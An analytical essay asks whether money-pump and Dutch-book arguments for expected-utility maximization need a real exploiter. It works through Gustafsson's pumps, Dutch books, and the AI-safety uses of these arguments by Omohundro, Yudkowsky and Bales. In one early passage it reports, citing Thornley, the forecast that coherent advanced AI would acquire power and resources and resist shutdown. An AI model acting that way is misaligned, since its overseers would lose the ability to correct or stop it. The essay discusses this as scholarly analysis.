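# Do money-pump coherence arguments need an adversary that actually exists?

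## The argument from exploitation to expected utility

A money pump is a series of choices through which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is the counterpart for beliefs, a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own degrees of belief but together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers use both to argue that rational preferences and beliefs must have the structure that expected utility theory describes. Some writers on artificial intelligence also argue that an advanced AI system will be too competent to lose in these ways, so it will come to behave as an expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices can all be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

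In the textbook versions of the argument, somebody offers the agent trades or bets to profit from them. Most agents never meet such an exploiter. Does the conclusion about AI depend on the agent meeting one?

The answer matters because the argument's conclusion is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a critique of the argument, Thornley (2023) writes that people who use it typically expect an expected-utility maximizer to appear to pursue goals, to tend to acquire power and resources, and to resist attempts to shut it down or change what it wants. If the argument needs an exploiter, it applies mainly to systems that trade or compete with others able to find their weaknesses; otherwise, it applies to almost any sufficiently capable system.

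### Expected utility and its axioms

The theory starts from preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, where a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. A country walk on a day with a 30% chance of rain is a prospect, and so is an afternoon in a museum. Suppose each outcome *o* has a number *u(o)*, its utility. The expected utility of a prospect *X* is then the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

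$$EU(X) = \sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

An expected-utility maximizer assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk, 2 to a wet walk and 7 to the museum. With a 30% chance of rain, the walk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so the agent goes walking. With a 40% chance, the walk's expected utility drops to 6.8, so the agent goes to the museum.

The argument doesn't require the agent to calculate expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates this with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, his spending will look as though he had put a price on a life (leaving aside options too large for his budget). He might, for instance, accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more than $600,000. His choices would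 then fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a number.

The usual argument for expecting an agent's preferences to fit such numbers relies on four conditions, the axioms of expected utility theory. The examples of how to break them come from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

- *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and is not indifferent either, breaks this axiom.
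- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Take a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and so prefers one lump to two, and two to three, to keep the sugar down. She can taste a difference of two lumps, though, and prefers three to one.
- *Independence.* Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both X and Y does not change the agent's preference between them. Someone breaks this axiom who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice is just the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to both sides.
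- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other such gamble. Someone breaks it who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

Completeness rules out what philosophers call preferential gaps, so it requires more than that an agent do something when facing two options. Thornley distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference by adding a dollar to one option. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. A person torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may well stay torn when the egg comes with a dollar, and if so, she has a preferential gap.

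John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function *u* such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y. Results of this type are called representation theorems because they show that preferences meeting certain consistency conditions can be represented by numbers. The numbers are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, much like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

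However, the theorem involves no trades or losses. Thornley stresses that it leaves open why an agent should care about violating an axiom, which money-pump arguments are meant to explain.

### A pump and a book

Gustafsson opens his book with an example about a dean and a newly hired professor in 1955. The university has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige costs him only a little salary. But he prefers C to A because the salary difference between them is large, so his preferences are cyclic. He already holds A when the dean begins to offer swaps at $20 each.

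| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

He ends with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps. No utility function fits these preferences, since A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A. If he won't pay $20 for one of the swaps, the dean can charge a cent, assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it.

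The professor followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative was at least as good in every case and better in some. He could have refused every swap and kept both A and his $60. He also took each offer as if it were the last. A professor who looked ahead would have stopped early, so Gustafsson goes on to build pumps that work on agents with foresight.

The simplest Dutch book uses a single coin toss. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the assumption behind it, that an agent's degree of belief in a claim matches the price at which the agent would buy or sell a bet on that claim. An agent that believes to degree 0.6 that the coin will land heads will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. If the agent also believes to degree 0.7 that the coin will *not* land heads, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in that case. The two tickets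 cost $1.30 and exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 30 cents however the coin lands.

Degrees of belief that add up to less than 1 can also be exploited. An agent with degrees of belief of 0.4 and 0.5 will sell the two tickets for a total of 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. Only degrees of belief that sum to exactly 1, as the probability axioms require, avoid a guaranteed loss. Yudkowsky gives a version without tickets, in which the first agent is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it does not, in exchange for one apple. The agent values this deal at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it gives up one apple and gets 0.8 back.

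Frank Ramsey introduced this kind of argument in 1926. It would have little force if everybody were open to such losses so, as Hájek points out, it also needs a proof that nobody can make a Dutch book against betting prices that obey the probability axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this in 1955. Together, the two theorems give an exact test of consistency, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to apply to the probability estimates of AI models. But the test covers only beliefs. An agent whose probabilities obey the axioms can still have the professor's preferences, so an argument for expected utility needs money pumps as well as Dutch books. In what follows, "coherent" describes both preferences that satisfy the four axioms and degrees of belief that satisfy the probability axioms.

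### How the argument reached AI

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems will converge on a single architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Thornley thinks this paper is the likely source of the claim that an agent is open to exploitation unless it maximizes expected utility. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) describes tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He wrote that self-improving systems will come to express their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

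Omohundro gives the short version of his reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008. He defines a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Neither this definition nor his first example involves an exploiter. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, without anyone selling it anything.

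Omohundro then introduced adversaries as a source of pressure. Rivals have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, and natural selection works in a similar way on species. He noted that markets and evolution act only on the flaws that competitors are exploiting at the time. He thought a self-improving AI would go further by examining its own design for every possible vulnerability, including those nobody had yet used, and removing them where this didn't take too many resources. The founding statement of the argument already contained three ways to get from incoherence to coherence, only one of which involves a real adversary.

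Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, written for the online reference site Arbital, gave the argument the form in which most people in AI safety know it. His agent prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, accepts two free swaps, and is back at mushroom without the penny. Yudkowsky presents this as one of a large family of results that point to the same conclusion, that an agent that follows no dominated strategies will look from outside like one with consistent probabilities and utilities. For readers who do not see why it is bad for a penny to change hands, a footnote removes the exploiter by letting the penny stand for the time spent moving slices around, which nobody gets.

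His conclusion about machines is more careful than some later summaries of it. It concerns how a sufficiently advanced AI would look *to us*, by default and at least approximately, if we could not see it going in circles. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* adds a reason to expect that we could not, which is that the process that made the system so capable will probably have removed the self-defeating behaviour that humans can notice.

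*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, still uses the argument. Levine states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and then asks why anyone should expect an agent to satisfy its axioms. He answers that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade round a cycle, so competition may select over time for agents that fit the theory. He also mentions a route that doesn't involve trades, since developers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward.

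### The argument as premises

The philosopher Adam Bales has reconstructed the argument to show what each part contributes. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks, and he treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. His reconstruction has three premises.

- *Exploitability.* For each of the four axioms there is an argument showing that a series of trades could lead any agent that violates the axiom to a guaranteed loss.
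- *Avoidance.* AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- *Informativeness.* Knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximized expected utility helps people make practically useful predictions about what it will do.

Exploitability implies that a system violating any of the four axioms is open to a sure loss, and Avoidance implies that no AGI is. Together they imply that AGI will satisfy all four axioms and so, by the representation theorem, behave as an expected-utility maximizer. This derivation doesn't use Informativeness. Bales includes it to address a common worry that any behaviour fits some utility function, which would make the conclusion uninformative. He also doubts Avoidance, because a system may lose more by making itself fully immune than it would by remaining exploitable.

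A system is exploitable if someone *could* offer it trades that would leave it with a loss. To conclude that actual systems will avoid being exploitable, the argument needs a reason why a possible loss should shape a system that may never suffer it.

Thornley states the argument in terms of dominated strategies rather than exploitability, and he reserves the word "exploited" for cases where the agent's loss is another's gain. Omohundro's driver follows a dominated strategy on an empty road, with no one there to gain from the loss. An argument built on dominated strategies can therefore count losses that involve no second party, but its proponents still have to show that an incoherent agent will run into them.

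### Irrational, vulnerable, or on the way out

Discussions of money pumps often conflate three claims: that incoherence is irrational, that an incoherent agent would lose if someone made it certain offers, and that advanced AI systems will become coherent. Thornley notes that philosophers outside AI safety generally use money pumps to support the normative claim that incoherence is irrational, while writers on AI safety use them to support the prediction that advanced AI systems will become coherent. Whether it matters that an exploiter exists may depend on which claim is being made.

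The conditional claim, about what would happen if the offers came, can be true without an actual exploiter. It describes a vulnerability, and a glass is fragile even if no one ever touches it. The claim also doesn't require bad intentions, since, as Hájek remarks, a bumbling or even kindly bookmaker could accidentally sell an agent a losing set of bets. But it does depend on the details of the offers and how much of the sequence the agent can foresee.

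The normative claim depends largely on whether a merely possible exploiter is enough. Gustafsson holds that it is, because an agent's rationality cannot depend on which situations it happens to meet. If a set of preferences would force the agent into irrationality in some possible situation, he concludes, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He says that he neither assumes money pumps are likely nor tries to show that acyclic preferences are useful. Hájek reports the worry that an agent who rightly believes there are no bookmakers around to exploit it has no practical reason to guard against them.

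The predictive claim is causal, and being vulnerable to exploitation doesn't by itself change a system, just as a glass doesn't get sturdier because it would break if it fell. Something has to act on the system, whether that is losses it actually suffers, trainers or markets that select against those losses, or its own search for flaws that might later cause losses. An exploiter could cause such losses, but so might fuel burned on the road between Memphis and Chicago. Even if everything in Gustafsson's book is right, the forecast about AI could fail if nothing pushed a system to give up its irrational preferences. Training might also produce coherent systems even if incoherence were not irrational.

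## How a money pump works and what its operator needs

The professor with the three contracts lost $60 because he judged each swap as though no other would follow. An agent that looks ahead is harder to exploit, and the exploiter has to plan around its foresight. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson works out schemes for each of the four axioms. Some schemes force a rational agent to pay, while others only allow it to, and the exploiter needs different things for each kind.

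### The three-trade pump against an agent with foresight

Gustafsson draws each pump as a decision tree, with a numbered node wherever the agent must accept or refuse an offer. The agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson writes A⁻ for a souring of A, a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Here A⁻ is A minus a payment so small that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. The agent also prefers C to A⁻, as one would expect given that it prefers C to A.

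| Node | Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C for A | goes to node 2 | keeps A |
| 2 | B for C | goes to node 3 | keeps C |
| 3 | A⁻ for B | ends with A⁻ | keeps B |

An agent that takes the offers one at a time accepts all three and pays for what it already had. An agent that uses backward induction starts from the end of the tree and predicts its later choices before making earlier ones. At node 3 it would accept, because it prefers A⁻ to B. Accepting at node 2 would therefore leave it with A⁻, while refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse. At node 1 it is therefore choosing between A and C, and it takes C.

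The agent stops there, with its preferences still cyclic. It has paid nothing and holds something it prefers to what it started with, while the exploiter has swapped C for A and made no money.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe an earlier remedy in which a persistent exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, making at most three offers in total. The agent can no longer stop at C. If it refuses B in the second round, the exploiter offers B again in the third, and the agent accepts because no more offers follow. Its choice in the second round is therefore between A⁻ (if it accepts now and again in the third round) and B (if it waits), and it prefers A⁻. Refusing the first offer would also have led it to B, by similar reasoning. Its first choice is therefore also between A⁻ and B, so it makes all three trades and pays.

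This pump relies on the agent's predictions about what it would do after making a mistake. If accepting the first offer is rational, an agent that refused it has already made a mistake, and it may doubt that it would choose well later. Gustafsson gives a set of predicted mistakes that would make it rational to refuse the first offer, in which case the pump fails.

### Paying at the first node

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz introduced the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this problem. It uses the same goods in the opposite order, and the trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

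| Node | Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ for A | ends with A⁻ | goes to node 2 |
| 2 | B for A | ends with B | goes to node 3 |
| 3 | C for A | ends with C | keeps A |

In the first offer, the exploiter invites the agent to hand over some money and keep what it has. The agent accepts this absurd-looking offer because it reasons backward from the end of the tree. At node 3, it would swap A for C. At node 2, it would foresee this, so it would choose B over C. At node 1, its choice is therefore between A⁻ and B, and it pays because it prefers A⁻.

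The agent pays to protect itself from its own later choices. It could keep A for free by refusing three times, but it knows it wouldn't. If it refuses the first offer, it will end up with B, which it likes less than A minus a small fee.

This version requires the agent to have much less trust in its own rationality. Every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings, so the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing at both node 1 and node 2 were rational. Then the agent would still be rational at node 3 and take C, and it would know this at node 2. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So if the agent can reach node 2 without a mistake, it takes B there. It knows this at node 1, where it prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing at node 1 is irrational too.

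The fee can be large. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the one it prefers costs a cent more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the tree backwards, with each earlier offer costing one cent more than the next. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts that first offer. The tree contains 100,000,002 offers, and the agent has to believe that the exploiter would really go through them.

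Paying at node 1 may seem sensible, since the agent cannot control what it will choose later, and Gustafsson agrees that the choice seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure prevents the agent from carrying out the plan that would keep A for free.

### A switch, a coin and a penny

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* bases its pump for independence on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In Yudkowsky's slightly adapted version, one group of people chooses between 1A and 1B, and another chooses between 2A and 2B.

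| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | $1 million |
| 1B | 90% | $5 million |
| 2A | 50% | $1 million |
| 2B | 45% | $5 million |

Most people in the first group prefer 1A, and most in the second prefer 2B. No utility function fits an agent that has both preferences. Set the utility of winning nothing to 0, and write *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of the two prizes in millions. The two preferences then require

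$$u(1) > 0.9\,u(5) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45\,u(5) > 0.5\,u(1)$$

Doubling the second inequality gives 0.9*u*(5) > *u*(1), which contradicts the first. The two inequalities conflict because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player plays 1A or 1B.

Yudkowsky's exploiter has a switch with two positions, A and B, which determines whether the agent will play 1A or 1B if a coin lands tails. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the agent is in effect holding 2A, and since it prefers 2B, it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent is now holding 1B but prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has then spent two cents to return the switch to where it started. If the coin lands heads, the agent wins nothing whatever the switch's position, and it has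 still spent a penny. In both cases, it does worse than if it had left the switch alone.

But like the professor, this agent doesn't look ahead. If it did, it would predict that it would move the switch back after tails, so the first penny would buy nothing, and it would keep the penny.

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump solves this by taking the payment first, as in the Upfront pump. When it is applied to Yudkowsky's gambles, the switch starts at B, so the agent holds 2B. The exploiter offers to let the agent move the switch to A for free if the coin lands tails, but the agent can pay a penny before the toss to cancel that offer. The agent knows that it would move the switch after tails, because it prefers 1A to 1B. Leaving the offer open thus amounts to holding 2A, while paying means holding 2B minus a penny. With so much money at stake, the agent prefers the second, so it pays. It could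 have kept 2B for free by ignoring both offers.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, build a similar pump for agents that dislike betting on unknown odds. The example has two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Someone will draw a ball from each, and a ticket pays $100 if a specified urn yields a specified colour. Many people prefer a ticket on red from the known urn to a ticket on red from the unknown urn, and likewise for black.

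Suppose the agent will learn whether the two balls have the same colour. If they do, tickets on the same colour pay in exactly the same cases whichever urn they are for, so the agent has no reason to prefer either urn. If the colours differ, a ticket on red from the unknown urn pays exactly when a ticket on black from the known urn does. An agent that knows this no longer prefers the known urn for tickets on red if it likes black from the known urn at least as much as red. If it likes red at least as much as black, it no longer prefers the known urn for tickets on black.

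So for at least one colour, the agent's preference for the known urn will vanish whatever it learns. The exploiter first gives the agent a known-urn ticket on that colour, with a small fee attached. The agent foresees that once it has the news, it would swap this ticket for an unknown-urn ticket with no fee. It dislikes that prospect now, so it pays a second fee to avoid both the news and the later offer. Here the exploiter has to control what the agent learns as well as what it can trade.

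All these pumps assume that the agent cannot commit to a plan of refusing trades. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, defends agents that violate independence and denies that this makes them exploitable.

### Allowing the loss without forcing it

Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump because an agent with a preferential gap between two options has no preference that would lead it to accept or refuse a trade between them. Suppose a woman is torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and is still torn when a dollar is added to the egg. In Gustafsson's Single-Souring Money Pump, she starts with the egg and the dollar. The exploiter offers her the album in exchange for both. If she accepts, the exploiter then offers to trade her the egg, without the dollar, for the album.

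If she makes both swaps, she has lost a dollar. Taking the egg at the second offer isn't irrational, since she doesn't prefer the album to it. But keeping the album isn't irrational either, and if she keeps it, the exploiter has given up an album for an egg and a dollar, which may not be a good deal. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, and *non-forcing* if going along is never irrational but is optional at one or more steps. The Upfront pump is forcing, while the Single-Souring pump is at best non-forcing.

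Gustafsson thinks that even this overestimates the exploiter, because a careful owner would refuse the first offer. None of the possible outcomes of accepting is better, by her own preferences, than the egg and the dollar, and one is worse. He defends this caution as a requirement of rationality and uses it to construct a forcing pump, the Precaution Money Pump.

Suppose she has the egg and two dollars, and that a difference of a dollar or two never settles her choice between the egg and the album. The exploiter makes her up to four offers and stops once she accepts one.

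1. She pays one dollar and keeps the egg and the other dollar.
2. She pays two dollars and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps everything for the album and a dollar.
4. She swaps everything for the album alone.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the third, she could therefore end up with the album alone, which is worse than the album and a dollar, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to the album and a dollar. So a cautious owner accepts the third offer. At the second, she is choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, so again she might accept or refuse. If she refuses the first, she could then end up with the egg alone, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to the egg and a dollar. So she pays the dollar, although she could have refused all four offers and kept everything.

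This argument requires her to ignore the past. Gustafsson assumes throughout that what is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Without that assumption, she could refuse to end up with the egg alone because she had earlier turned down the egg with a dollar. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems*, when discussing the pump for completeness, that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false. Exploitation is also difficult in practice because two agents with the same preferential gap may act differently, depending on how each chooses when it has no preference.

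### Continuity and the price of removing a tiny risk

The person who refuses any risk of death for a second candy bar violates continuity. In Gustafsson's Lexi-Pessimist Pump, she starts with a gamble that gives her two bars with probability *q* and sudden death otherwise. The exploiter offers her two bars for certain, minus a small fixed fee. She prefers one bar to the gamble however close *q* is to 1, and she prefers two bars minus the fee to one bar. By transitivity, she prefers the exploiter's offer to the gamble, so she pays the fee.

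She would pay the same fee to remove a risk of one in ten, one in a million or one in a trillion. The smaller the risk, the closer the exploiter comes to taking her money for nothing. A matching scheme, the Lexi-Optimist Pump, works on an agent that prefers any chance of the best outcome, however small, to the certainty of the middle one. That agent will pay a fixed fee for a chance as small as the exploiter likes.

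Neither scheme produces a sure loss, because the agent gets something for her money. In the unlikely case where she would have died, the fee saved her life. To show that paying is irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount when the agent is arbitrarily likely to get nothing for it. He finds this principle compelling but concedes that it may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses.

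Gustafsson describes preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, violate continuity, and cannot lead to a sure loss in any pump. These preferences rank prospects by the probability of the worst outcome, and better outcomes only break ties. So even if every other step of the argument works, the threat of a sure loss doesn't establish that an agent must maximize expected utility. Bales makes the same point about AI, and adds that a system might violate continuity for an understandable reason, for example because it assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering. It would then pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of that outcome, however small. To profit from this, an adversary would still have to persuade the system that paying the adversary was the best use of its money.

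### What the exploiter must have

The trees show what the exploiter needs to run each scheme. In the table, "goods" means anything the exploiter must be able to supply, including control over a switch.

| Pump | What the exploiter must know | Goods | Later offers the agent must expect | Must the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the cycle, and a fee the agent will accept | B and C | none, and it fails if the agent foresees them | only without foresight |
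| Upfront | the cycle, and a fee the agent will accept | B and C | B for A, then C for A | yes |
| Yudkowsky's switch | both preferences between gambles | the switch, before and after the toss | none, and it fails if the agent foresees the second | only without foresight |
| Independence | both preferences between gambles, and a fee | the switch, before and after the toss | a free move to A after tails | yes |
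| Single-Souring | the gap, and a fee too small to close it | the album | the egg without the dollar | no |
| Precaution | the gap, and fees too small to close it | the album and a dollar | the second, third and fourth offers | yes, if it is cautious |
| Lexi-Pessimist | that the agent accepts no risk of the worst outcome | two bars for certain | none | yes, but the loss is not certain |

An exploiter who misjudges the agent's preferences can lose. In the Upfront pump, if the fee is so large that the agent prefers B to A⁻, the agent refuses at node 1 and takes B at node 2, so the exploiter gives up B and collects nothing. The order of the offers matters just as much, since the same agent with the same goods pays nothing in the standard pump.

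When the Upfront pump works, B and C never change hands. The agent pays only because it expects the exploiter to offer them if it refuses, so the exploiter must make that expectation credible. The exploiter must also convince the agent that no one will make those offers once it has paid. If someone could still offer B and then C to an agent holding A⁻, the agent would take B, just as it would have before, and the fee would not have protected it. The exploiter therefore needs some control over what everyone else offers, which is hard to arrange in an open market, though a decision tree can simply stipulate it.

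Gustafsson also requires that the exploiter risk nothing. He therefore rejects as an exploitation scheme a set-up in which an agent with cyclic preferences, whatever it does, ends up paying for something it could have had for free, but the exploiter might have to hand over B or C in exchange for A. One objection is that the agent's behaviour looks just as foolish whether or not anybody profits. Gustafsson answers that if ending up with a soured version of something available were enough to show irrationality, some endless series of trades would make even clearly rational preferences count as irrational. The exploiter therefore has a part in his test of irrationality, which is whether the agent pays for what it could have kept by turning down every offer.

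### Why the exploiter may not know more than the agent

Gustafsson requires the agent to know the money pump's whole set-up in advance and forbids the exploiter from relying on anything about the future that the agent doesn't know. Rabinowicz likewise describes the exploiter in such arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does.

Someone with better information can exploit even a perfectly coherent agent. A coherent agent that believes a coin is fair will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. If the seller has already seen that it landed tails, the agent is certain to lose 50 cents, though nothing is wrong with its preferences or its degrees of belief. A pump that relied on hidden knowledge therefore could not show that incoherence caused the loss. The same problem arises if an exploiter bluffs in the Upfront pump by announcing offers of B and C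 without having either. The exploiter may well collect the fee, but that would be fraud, which can fool a coherent agent too.

These rules serve a philosophical argument. An operator who only wanted money would break them, and would do better not to mention the next trade to an agent that takes offers one at a time. But then the agent's losses would depend on its lack of foresight as well as its preferences, and it could avoid many of those losses by learning to look ahead, without changing its preferences.

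### Who could run a pump in practice

Bales argues that an AI system would lose anything to a money pump only if some other agent knew its preferences, wanted to take advantage of them, and had the means to do so. If a system's incoherent preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. If nobody meets all three conditions, Bales argues, the system gains nothing from being immune to money pumps.

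Competition among exploiters might reduce what each of them earns, but, as Gustafsson points out, the victims would still lose their money.

Bales also doubts that coherence would protect a system from a determined adversary. People rarely take advantage of each other by finding a cycle in someone's preferences. Employers who exploit workers rely on economic power, and in extreme cases on threats or violence. Fraudsters give their victims false information, well-informed investors profit from less informed ones, and states extract concessions by threatening military force. These methods all work on agents that satisfy every axiom, so an adversary who finds that an AI system's preferences are coherent can use one of them instead.

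Bales allows that immunity to money pumps has some value if there is a practical possibility that someone will run a pump, and some chance that this person would not use another method when the pump failed. How much value depends on who the system deals with. Cyclic preferences are a greater risk for a trading system whose counterparties can test its preferences with thousands of small offers than for a system that trades with nobody. Consistent preferences do not protect either system from other methods, such as a forged invoice.

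## Whether a merely possible exploiter is enough

Few agents will ever deal with someone who knows their preferences, controls the right goods and can credibly promise the right later offers. Philosophers who defend money-pump arguments mostly accept this but reply that it doesn't matter, because a pump reveals a fault that the agent's preferences have whether or not anyone exploits it.

### Gustafsson's two principles

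In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson gets from a possible loss to actual irrationality in two steps, and he states a principle for each.

The Principle of Unexploitability concerns an agent that knows the whole decision problem and could end up with X or with X⁻, a souring of X that it likes less. Exactly one of its available plans amounts to refusing everything an exploiter offers, and that plan leaves it with X. Another available plan leaves it with X⁻. According to the principle, a rational agent does not follow the plan that leads to X⁻.

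Only agents that actually pay violate this principle, so someone with cyclic preferences who never encounters a money pump does not violate it. Gustafsson therefore adds the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if there is a possible situation in which a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then some requirement of rationality rules out that combination in *all* possible situations.

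The professor with the three contracts has cyclic preferences, which in the Upfront pump would force him to pay the dean for a contract he already holds. That payment would violate Unexploitability. By Preferential Invulnerability, his preferences are therefore irrational even if he spends his whole career at a university where nobody swaps contracts.

The second principle is based on the idea that there is no "rational luck". Suppose two professors have the same cyclic preferences, but one works under a corrupt dean and the other under an honest one. The second professor keeps his money only because his dean is honest, which doesn't make him more rational than the first. For the same reason, Gustafsson does not try to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

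Logicians judge rules of inference in a similar way. A rule is invalid if it could lead from true premises to a false conclusion, even if everyone who uses it happens to reach true conclusions. The main question is whether preferences should be judged this way too. Someone who thinks preferences are rational if they serve an agent well in the circumstances it can expect will reject Preferential Invulnerability, and may not be persuaded by the intuition about luck.

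### Preferences that nobody could pump

The exploiter need not exist, but the pump must be possible, because Preferential Invulnerability covers only possible situations. Gustafsson calls the pump's possibility a substantial assumption and discusses a case in which that assumption seems to fail.

A woman can spend her holiday at home, in Rome or in the mountains. She prefers staying at home to Rome if those are her only options, and she prefers Rome to mountaineering. But she prefers mountaineering to staying at home if those are her only options, because staying at home would then make her a coward. These preferences do not yet form a cycle, because staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome for her from staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

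Now suppose she also prefers mountaineering to staying at home *when Rome is the only alternative*. That completes a cycle, but no exploiter, however resourceful, could run the pump. Nobody can offer her this last choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative.

Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as the same when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He thinks rationality allows the woman to care about being a coward but not about which alternative she had. Staying at home with Rome as the only alternative therefore counts as the same outcome as staying at home without being a coward. Someone could offer her a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, so the pump is possible.

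This makes the argument less neutral. Money pumps are appealing because they seem to show that an agent is irrational by the standard of its own preferences, whatever those are about. Here the argument also needs a claim about what the woman may rationally care about, and if she cares about the alternatives for their own sake, she can reject the argument.

### The Dutch book as an illustration

Defenders of Dutch book arguments have their own way of doing without an exploiter. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz gives numbers that can be applied to a football match. An agent believes to degree 1/2 that the home team will win, to degree 1/2 that the away team will win, and only to degree 3/4 that either team will win. The probability axioms require the third number to be the sum of the first two. A bookie sells the agent a ticket on each team and buys from the agent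 a ticket that pays if either team wins. Each winning ticket pays $20, and each ticket's price is fair by the agent's own degrees of belief.

| Result | Home ticket, bought for $10 | Away ticket, bought for $10 | "No draw" ticket, sold for $15 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +$10 | −$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Away win | −$10 | +$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Draw | −$10 | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 |

The home and away tickets together pay exactly what the "no draw" ticket pays, so the agent values the same payout at $20 when it comes as two tickets and at $15 when it comes as one.

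Many philosophers think this double valuation is the real fault. When Ramsey introduced the argument, he first said that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would make choices that depended on exactly how the options were presented, which he called absurd. He then added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has developed this reading since 1980. He treats the probability axioms as conditions for valuing bets consistently, however they are described.

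Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, presents the Dutch book as a drama in which a bookie sells the agent something at a high price and buys the same thing, or an equivalent, back at a low one. The sure loss vividly shows that the agent has given "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing", a flaw he calls divided-mind inconsistency. People who object that there are no cunning bettors, or that many bets would never pay off, are criticizing the drama, not the flaw. Armendt admits that the scenario is artificial, since the agent has to announce its odds and accept bets of any size at those odds. He asks only that the scenario resemble ordinary choice under uncertainty well enough to illustrate something about such choice.

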